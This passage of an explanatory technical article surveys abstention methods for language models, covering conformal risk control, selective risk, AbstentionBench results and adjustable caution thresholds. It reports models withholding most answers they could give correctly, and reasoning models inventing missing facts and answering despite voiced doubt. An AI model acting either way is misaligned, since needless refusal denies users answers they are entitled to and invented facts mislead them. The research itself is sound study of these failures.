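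With 1,000 held-out questions and a limit of 2%, the cut-off may let through at most 19 wrong answers. The calculation adds 1 to the count of wrong answers in case the next question also gets a wrong answer.

The method works with any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one, although a poor score leads to more abstentions. It assumes that the new question and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. This is true if they are all random draws from the same source.

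A limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions can still allow a high error rate among the questions a system chooses to answer. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 100 and gets 20 of those wrong. Its wrong-answer rate is 2% over all questions but 20% among the answers. A user who sees only the answers experiences the 20% rate, which is called the selective risk.

Standard conformal prediction guarantees that a set of possible answers will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In *CAP*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) train a policy that adjusts the risk level for each input and chooses among giving one answer, giving a set of answers and abstaining. They report that the policy kept the 90% rate and improved detection of false answers. But a set can contain the right answer along with several wrong ones, so this rate does not limit the selective risk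 either.

### Controlling errors among the answers

Selective risk is harder to control because it can rise or fall as the cut-off loosens. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) first rewrite the limit as a condition on a sum. For a limit of 20%, each wrong answer adds 0.8, each right answer subtracts 0.2, and each abstention adds 0. A hundred answers with 20 errors add up to 20 × 0.8 − 80 × 0.2 = 0, and the sum is negative whenever the error rate is below 20%.

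An earlier method, LEC, chose the loosest cut-off at which this sum was −1 or lower on the held-out questions. But trying many cut-offs and keeping the loosest that passes favors those that pass by luck. Wang and colleagues constructed an example with 25 held-out questions in which LEC's selective risk was 20.8%, above its guaranteed limit of 20%.

Their replacement, SC-LEC, first uses one set of labeled questions to find a cautious cut-off, called the anchor, whose error rate is reliably below the limit. It then uses a second set to decide how far to loosen the anchor, within a fixed maximum. The less conservative of its two versions sets that maximum by assuming that every additional answer is wrong. For example, if the limit is 20% and the anchor allows answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, with 30 errors, loosening it could add up to 112 answers, because 142 errors in 712 answers is just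 under 20%. The actual maximum is somewhat lower to allow for sampling error.

With a limit of 20%, the results for Qwen2.5-32B over 100 random splits of the data were:

| Questions | Anchor: answered | Errors | SC-LEC: answered | Errors | LEC: answered | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 67.3% | 5.4% | 77.5% | 7.8% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 2.6% | 99.9% | 4.7% | 99.9% | 4.7% |
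| TriviaQA | 37.2% | 9.9% | 39.0% | 10.4% | 63.8% | 20.2% |

On CommonsenseQA, SC-LEC withheld more than a fifth of the answers, although the model could have answered nearly every question and stayed under the limit. With a different rule for choosing the anchor, the model answered almost every question. On TriviaQA, a smaller Qwen2.5 model answered only 0.4% of questions. Learn then Test, an established method with a different kind of guarantee, answered more questions than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 comparisons.

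SC-LEC's guarantee also holds only on average over repeated calibrations and future questions, so selective risk can exceed the limit for a particular cut-off, subject or group of users.

### When new questions differ from the old ones

A change in the mix of questions alone can break these guarantees. Suppose a system's answers are wrong 5% of the time on easy questions and 35% of the time on hard ones. If 80% of its answers are to easy questions, the overall error rate is 11%. If that share falls to 20%, the error rate rises to 29%, even though the model and the cut-off are the same. Such changes matter in practice, as shown by the selector that worked on TriviaQA but did not score above zero on NQ-Open.

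Users may also ask questions that have no definite answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. The questions fall into six groups:

- questions whose answer nobody knows
- questions with a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training
- questions that depend on personal opinion
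- questions that lack a necessary fact
- questions whose intent is unclear

In one example, the question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing. Any definite dose would be a guess, so a system should abstain at almost any threshold. If it gives a dose anyway, the model has usually misjudged whether it can answer, and a stricter threshold helps only if the confidence score reflects the missing fact.

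The main measure was recall, the share of questions that called for abstention on which the model abstained. Asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise also counted as abstaining. A Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknown facts to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing information. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall.

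Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason lowered their abstention recall by 24% on average. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Recall also fell on standard mathematics and science problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary facts. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, and some expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

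Across checkpoints of the Tülu 3 models, recall mostly improved when developers trained on example responses and then on preferences, but fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The pattern suggests that this reward is a cause, since it doesn't train a model to recognize when a problem can't be solved.

Later work supports the finding but suggests the loss of abstention ability is reversible. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable, even when they fail to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models from six families and again found that they abstained less reliably than their instruction-tuned versions. They reasoned at least as long on unanswerable questions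 as on answerable ones, and rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain also improved abstention without causing many more needless abstentions.

### Abstaining where good policies disagree

Past records show the result of only one action per case, and Sawarni and colleagues make up for the missing results by weighting. If one in five similar patients received a treatment, each of those patients counts five times when estimating how the whole group would have fared on it. Their method then has four steps:

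1. Use half of the data to find the policy with the highest estimated value.
2. Collect all the policies that the data can't clearly show to be worse.
3. Change each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. Use the other half of the data to choose the version with the highest value, counting a small bonus for abstaining.

Sawarni and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far a learned policy falls short of the best one when abstaining earns a fixed bonus over choosing a treatment at random. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data, so 100 times as much data cuts it to about a hundredth. Without the bonus, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so the same increase cuts it to about a tenth. But the bound also depends on the size of the bonus, and halving the bonus doubles the bound.

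Someone still has to choose the bonus, and one of their results ties it to a quantity people can discuss, which is how much outcomes have changed since the data were collected. If the average change could be as large as α, preparing for the worst case is equivalent to using a bonus of α/2, and the system should act only if the margin between the two treatments is larger than α. For example, if treatment effects may have shifted by 0.10, a margin of 0.07 is too small to act on.

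A clinic with an existing rule doesn't have to choose a single bonus. It can try several, use its existing rule wherever the resulting policy abstains, and adopt the first combination that is reliably better than the existing rule on separate data. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, this method chose a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more cases, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, though a simpler method did better with 500 or fewer. The evidence comes from artificial data, and the method handles only two treatments.

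### When one error could be catastrophic

Chow's threshold approaches 1 as the penalty for a wrong answer grows. With a penalty of 9,999 points, the threshold is 0.9999, and it would take about 30,000 answers in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.0001. If the possible loss is unlimited, no threshold below 1 is safe.

Liaw and Plaut base caution on how unfamiliar a situation is. Their system either abstains or follows an existing policy, which earns a reward of at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume the policy is beneficial in familiar situations and that its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. The system learns nothing about the policy when it abstains.

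They proved that trying the policy once, regardless of the situation, can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution can also fail. Suppose all 1,000 situations a system will face are equally unfamiliar, and the policy either earns 1 point every time or loses 999 every time. Trying it once could lose 999 points, while never trying it could forgo 1,000, so no method can guarantee a good result in both cases.

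When some situations are familiar, the algorithm acts only within a trusted region around them and stops wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its average regret shrinks towards zero over time, but the bound on regret grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation, so it is of little use for a language model whose hidden state contains thousands of numbers. The algorithm also assumes gradual change, which is doubtful for text, where adding "not" can reverse the right answer.

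### Who should choose the threshold

Training can teach a model how often its answers are right, but not how much an error matters. Tanwisuth and Leja list disagreement about how much errors matter as one of the basic difficulties of abstention. Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a legal complaint. A friend who recently filed one in the same court might reasonably answer, while a corporate lawyer from another jurisdiction might break professional rules by answering. The right threshold depends on who is answering and what is at stake, but training with one fixed penalty builds the developer's choice into the model.

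Developers can leave the threshold adjustable. Operators can already adjust it when it applies to a separate confidence score. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the adjustment into the model by training it on five levels of caution, with instructions that range from always attempting an answer to being "quite careful" and avoiding guesses. A right answer has a value of 1, an error 0, and an abstention c, which ranges from 0 to 0.8 depending on the instruction.

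Simply maximizing this reward worked badly. In a maze where an agent could look for the exit or retreat to a safe square, it almost never retreated when c was 0.1 and always retreated when c was 0.3 or more. The method by Arora and colleagues, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

(1 − c) × log(chance of a right answer) + c × log(1 − chance of an error)

The first term becomes extremely negative if the model stops giving right answers, which pushes the model away from refusing every question. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious setting lowered the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

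The setting c is not an exact threshold, though. Suppose a model has a fixed chance q of being right on a question. If q is below c, the model maximizes the formula by answering with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). With c = 0.8 and q = 0.2, it answers a quarter of the time, while under Chow's rule it would always abstain. The AIME figures also imply that at most two-thirds of the answers at the most cautious setting were right, while a threshold of 0.8 requires at least 80%.

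An adjustable threshold also leaves open who adjusts it. The operator of a medical assistant might prefer more answers, while a patient would bear the harm from a wrong one. Suppose one group thinks the penalty for an error should be 1 and another thinks it should be 9. Their thresholds are 0.5 and 0.9, so they agree on whether to answer when the probability of being correct is outside that range. Within the range, they could average the penalties to get 5, which gives a threshold of 0.83. Minimizing the larger of the two groups' possible losses gives the same threshold. But both methods assume a point is worth the same to each group, which the groups may also dispute.

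Choosing the strictest threshold on offer doesn't settle the matter, because abstaining can do harm too. When Zong and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B permission to say "I don't know", it answered only 0.2% of the questions. GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the right answers it could have given. The injured person who gets no answer may miss the deadline. If an abstention loses d points instead of scoring zero, the threshold becomes

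(λ − d) / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 4 for an error, a loss of 1 point for each abstention lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6.
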